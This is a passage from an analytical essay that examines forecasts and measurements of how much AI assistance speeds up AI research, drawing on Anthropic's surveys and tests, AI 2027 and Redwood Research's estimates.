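The same reader thought that this exaggerated the progress. The four models had not all solved the same problem, and together they had solved three of the 15. GPT-5.2 raised that total only to five. By this measure, the odds only doubled, from 3/12 to 5/10. The combined total suggests that the 7% baseline made the problems look harder than they were, although no single model achieved that total.

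Fifteen problems are also too few to measure a model's ability accurately. The 95% confidence interval for a score of five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The score settles the question, but on its own it is weak evidence for the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that experts "substantially" underestimate progress. The institute's earlier work is better evidence, because experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

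The changing problems make a record score harder to interpret. Suppose that a model has a one-in-three chance of solving any problem and takes four different sets of 15. It has about a 31% chance of solving at least eight problems, or 53%, on at least one set. The record could therefore rise from 33% to 53% without any improvement in the model. A later set might also be harder, so that a better model gets a lower score. Rebasing the experts' forecast onto a later set would require running the models behind the 7% baseline on the new problems, preferably on far more than 15 of them.

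## Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research work

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work, so a value of 1 means no effect. The kind of work being sped up is often not stated, even though published multiples refer to at least four different things. Forecasts of uplift in research usually start from someone's estimate, because nobody can rerun a company's year of research without AI. When METR changed its tasks, by contrast, it could run an old model on the new ones and measure how much the result changed.

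### Four kinds of speed-up

Only Anthropic has published figures for all four. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, gives the first three in the table below. The last comes from its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, where it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that threshold is a doubling.

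| Quantity | What the multiple compares | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a test program | Running time before and after AI rewrites the code | 52x |
| Coding | Code merged per engineer per day, mid-2026 and 2024 | 8x |
| A worker's whole output | Output with AI and without it, as staff estimate it | 4x |
| AI progress overall | Rate of improvement with AI's help and without it | Below 2x |

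These figures are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and that AI makes this part ten times as fast. A week's work now takes her 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so her output rises by a factor of 1.56. Even if coding took no time, her output would rise by a factor of only 1.67. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

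More of the gain disappears between staff and AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt gives a rough formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

algorithmic progress = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, staff who work four times as fast improve algorithms 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. If everyone at the invented engineer's company gained as much as she did, their tenfold speed-up in coding would make AI progress only 1.19 times as fast.

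The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt thinks the one for staff could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.7, which would change the 1.75 to 1.3 or 2.1. With his central numbers, doubling the rate of AI progress requires a staff speed-up of about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which means 40x if its 4x is a staff speed-up in Greenblatt's sense. At 40x, his formula gives progress more than five times as fast, though he trusts it only up to about 30x. Greenblatt and Anthropic probably mean different things by uplift.

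Greenblatt uses a staff speed-up of 4x to mean that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings. Speed-up can also be defined by how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish her usual week's work in half a week, then spends the other half on a clean-up that would take four weeks by hand. All of this would have taken her five weeks without AI, so the speed-up by this second definition is 5x. If the clean-up is worth only half a week of her usual work to the company, the speed-up by Greenblatt's definition is 1.5x.

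Such clean-ups are common. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. This problem affects Anthropic's 4x figure less than it might, because the poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. But Greenblatt's best guess in April was lower, at about 1.55x for all staff and 1.75x for research engineering.

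### Anthropic's training-code test

The 52x comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. The score is the running time of the starting code divided by that of the final code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

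The score depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. Suppose the code takes 520 seconds to run and Mythos Preview cuts that to 10, a 52x speed-up. If someone had already made the obvious fixes and cut the starting time to 130 seconds, the same final program would score only 13x. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the score as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have usually made the obvious fixes already. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's system card, also lists a 399x speed-up on a test of kernels, the low-level programs that do the calculations on AI chips. Comparing 399x with 52x is little help in judging which job the model does better, because each score depends on its own starting code.

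Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. The speedup rose from 3x to 52x in 11 months, a 17-fold improvement. The starting time cancels out of this ratio as long as every model gets the same code, but a different starting program could give a different ratio. With the 130-second version, Opus 4 could score 1x without changing anything, so Mythos Preview's 13x would be at most 13 times Opus 4's score.

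Claude's program runs 13 times as fast as the researcher's would after four to eight hours (52/4), but that doesn't mean Claude works 13 times as fast. To find that out, Anthropic would have to compare how long Claude and the researcher each take to reach the same speedup, such as 4x. A researcher with a whole week might also get well past 4x.

Another 17-fold rise would take the score to about 900x by March 2027. In the example, the training program would then have to finish in 0.6 seconds. Hardware sets a minimum time for any calculation, so this score has a ceiling, as RE-Bench's does. A forecaster would need to estimate how fast the program could possibly run before multiplying.

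### AI 2027's uplift forecast

*AI 2027* forecast that uplift for AI software research would reach 1.9x by the end of 2026. This uplift is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help when computing power and human staff stay the same. It corresponds to the 2.15 in Greenblatt's calculation, so it is normally smaller than the staff speed-up and larger than the effect on overall AI progress. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.9x uplift requires staff to work 3.2 times as fast and makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast.

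The uplift forecast scored badly in Lifland's grading mainly because his team lowered its baseline after publication. The team's estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

The same forecast can get very different grades if its baseline is revised afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters estimate uplift at 1.12x and predict that it will be 1.28x in a year. They later decide that uplift was really 1.04x at the start and reached 1.12x by the end of the year.

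| Method of grading | Predicted growth | Actual growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline, in points | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Revised baseline, in points | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Revised baseline, in doublings of uplift minus 1 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.3 |

By the first method, there has been no progress since the forecast. By the last, AI's contribution is still smaller than *AI 2027* predicted, but it is growing faster than predicted. The first method is the better test of whether the predicted uplift arrived on time, and the last is better for testing the growth rate. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, acknowledged that the lower starting estimate means progress is behind schedule, but said it also makes "pace" a less natural way to describe the gap.

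The forecast of 1.9x by December is still unresolved. If Anthropic's 4x were a staff speed-up in Greenblatt's sense, software research at the company would have been 2.15 times as fast in March 2026, already above the forecast. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55x implies that research was only 1.27 times as fast, which would make reaching 1.9x by December look unlikely.

Experiments have not established how much AI speeds up research work. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project also cites METR results showing speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

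### Staff surveys as a baseline

Forecasters therefore rely heavily on asking people how much AI helps them. Anthropic has done this repeatedly, but with different groups and different statistics:

| Survey | Who answered | Statistic | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Reported gain | 1.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Code | Median | 1.25x |
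| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Heavy users | Median | 2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Mean | 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median | 4x |

The August result comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. If the first two rows showed a trend, AI would have become less useful between August and September 2025, which is hard to believe. The multiple also depends on the statistic chosen, since the Opus 4.5 survey had a median of 2x but a mean of over 3x, according to Hjalmar Wijk, whom wunan quoted on LessWrong. Wijk suspected that the self-reports were inflated.

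Small samples make this worse. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* noted that individual gains in the Opus 4.6 survey ranged from 30% to 700%. With 16 respondents, one answer of 8x instead of 2x raises the mean by almost 0.4. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic still based its judgement of Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on this survey, because its models had saturated most of its tests.

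Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March 2026 was somewhat lower than 4x, partly because METR has shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt complains that the company published almost nothing about what it asked or how long people spent answering. He would rather have the views of employees who understand the different definitions than an unbiased sample of staff. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that in another survey about Mythos Preview, only one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

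A May 2026 survey by METR (2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by using the same wording for three dates. Respondents estimated how much AI raised the value of their work, giving 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. However, they were recalling 2025 from a year later, and METR has tentative reasons to think the answers are too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and actual gains.

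Records of finished work can provide a partial check on these forecasts. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the code changes of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

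### Multiplying uplift minus 1

The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project assumes that uplift minus 1, not uplift itself, grows by a constant factor:

future uplift = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Here t is the time until the target date and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Subtracting 1 gives the scale a proper zero, since an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing. The project cites Anthropic's surveys as showing a rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and the two scales turn those numbers into very different forecasts:

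| | Uplift itself | Uplift minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Seven months later | 4 | 3 |
| Growth | 3.2-fold | 12-fold |
| Doubling time | 4.2 months | 2 months |
| Uplift after another seven months | 12.8x | 37x |
| Uplift seven months before the first survey | 0.39x | 1.02x |

Both columns fit the two surveys perfectly, so the surveys can't show which scale is right. In the last row, subtracting 1 implies that AI made almost no difference to people's working speed in early 2025, which is more plausible than the drop to 39% of normal implied by doubling uplift itself. But subtracting 1 doesn't work when the starting point is a slowdown like the one in METR's trial, because uplift minus 1 is then negative and multiplying it makes the slowdown worse.

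The forecast replaces Mythos Preview's release date with the later date when the long-term trend would have reached the same capability, because the model was well above that trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lengthens the doubling time from two months to about 3.5. Going from 1.25x to 4x takes 3.6 doublings, so the correction in effect treats the seven months as about 12.5 months of normal progress.

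*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates a similar jump. A commenter on it quoted Anthropic's finding that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend, which also supports the correction. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, another seven months takes uplift from 4x to 13x. Doubling uplift itself gives 12.8x, but the two results are close only by coincidence.

According to the paper, Anthropic's employees probably overestimate uplift, but this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. This holds if they exaggerate the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. If staff reported twice the real gain both times, the true uplifts were 1.125x and 2.5x, and the gain still grew 12-fold. But if they overstated total uplift by 20% both times, the true uplifts were 1.04x and 3.33x, and the gain grew 56-fold, so correcting for the exaggeration would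 make the trend faster.

The objection that the two figures use different statistics and respondents is harder to dismiss. By the project's account, the 1.25x is a median for people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. If the forecast starts instead from the 1.5x in the August 2025 survey and keeps the seven-month interval, uplift minus 1 grows sixfold. Another sixfold increase over the next seven months gives 19x instead of 37x.

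Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimates are more cautious than the surveys. He puts coding uplift at 2x in August 2026 and expects the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20x. He estimates that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If uplift in August 2026 is instead 1.04x, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20x takes 44 months. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months.

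Small errors in a low baseline therefore have a large effect on the forecast. An uplift of 1.08x is only 4% higher than one of 1.04x, but the difference is a full doubling on this scale, or five months in Kokotajlo's forecast. Few opinion surveys could be precise enough to distinguish the two.

METR's respondents seem to have expected the doubling time to lengthen. Their answers for 2025 and 2026 imply that uplift minus 1 doubled in about seven months. At that rate, uplift would be 4.3x in March 2027, but they predicted 2.5x, which implies a doubling time of 20 months.

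A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the target because speeding up human programmers by any amount doesn't show that AI can work without them. Amdahl's law gives this objection some support. If people must still do 5% of coding work at the old speed and AI does the rest instantly, uplift is 20x, but the work would stop without the engineers. The project's full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

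### What Anthropic's early-2027 prediction implied

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Anthropic didn't say how much AI would be speeding up its engineers along the way, so Greenblatt inferred a schedule of these speedups in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true.

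He started from the schedule in *AI 2027*, where he placed powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had reached only the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario before powerful AI. But only 17 months remained until March 2027, his date for powerful AI under Anthropic's prediction. Since 17/27 is 0.63, he compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length. For example, the six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI became three and a half. He also adjusted some of the numbers by judgement.

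His schedule has AI speeding up research engineers by 1.3x in October 2025, 1.8x in March 2026, almost 3x in June and about 5x in September. These multiples cover the whole engineering job, including design and meetings. Most of the reported figures measure something else:

| Reported figure | What it measures | Schedule at about that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x–1.4x, Claude Sonnet 4.5 survey | Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | 1.3x |
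| 4x, Anthropic's March 2026 poll | Output of research staff on projects they would have done anyway | 1.8x |
| 1.75x, Greenblatt's April 2026 estimate | Research engineering, the same quantity | 1.8x to 3x |
| 2x, Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate | Coding only | 3x to 5x |

Greenblatt's April estimate is the only one that clearly uses the schedule's definition. It is a guess rather than a measurement, but it is very close to the 1.8x for March. It also suggests that his forecast was too low, since he had expected engineers to reach 1.75x only by the end of 2026. Treating Anthropic's 4x as the same quantity would make the company appear three to six months ahead of the schedule.

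By August, the schedule looks much too fast. It had AI speeding up an engineer's whole job by between 3x and 5x. Kokotajlo's figure for coding is 2x, which implies less than 2x for the whole job because AI usually speeds up coding more than the rest of the work.

The schedule also gives the length of engineering tasks that AI completes more than half the time inside the company. METR doesn't measure this, so Greenblatt multiplied METR's 50% time horizons by 0.5, his guess at how the two compare. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, an earlier post, had used the same ratio. Doubling the task lengths in the schedule therefore gives the METR horizons it requires:

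| Date | Task length in the schedule | METR horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One working day (8 hours) | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Two working weeks (80 hours) | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | Many months (at least 500 hours) | At least 1,000 hours |

METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview fits the schedule for March. But the horizon then had to double more than once a month to reach 160 hours by June. If METR's November results imply a horizon of about 40 hours, that is a quarter of the level required for June and at most a twenty-fifth of the level required for September.

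Greenblatt said it was unclear how his ratio of 0.5 would change. It now looks too high, since the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks, about three hours or less, is less than a tenth of 40 hours. For software tasks whose results are easy to check, however, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts horizons at around 20 times METR's, when the author had expected about four times. If the ratio was already 0.1 in March 2026, METR's 16 hours corresponded to less than two hours of work inside an AI company, and the schedule was already too fast by then.
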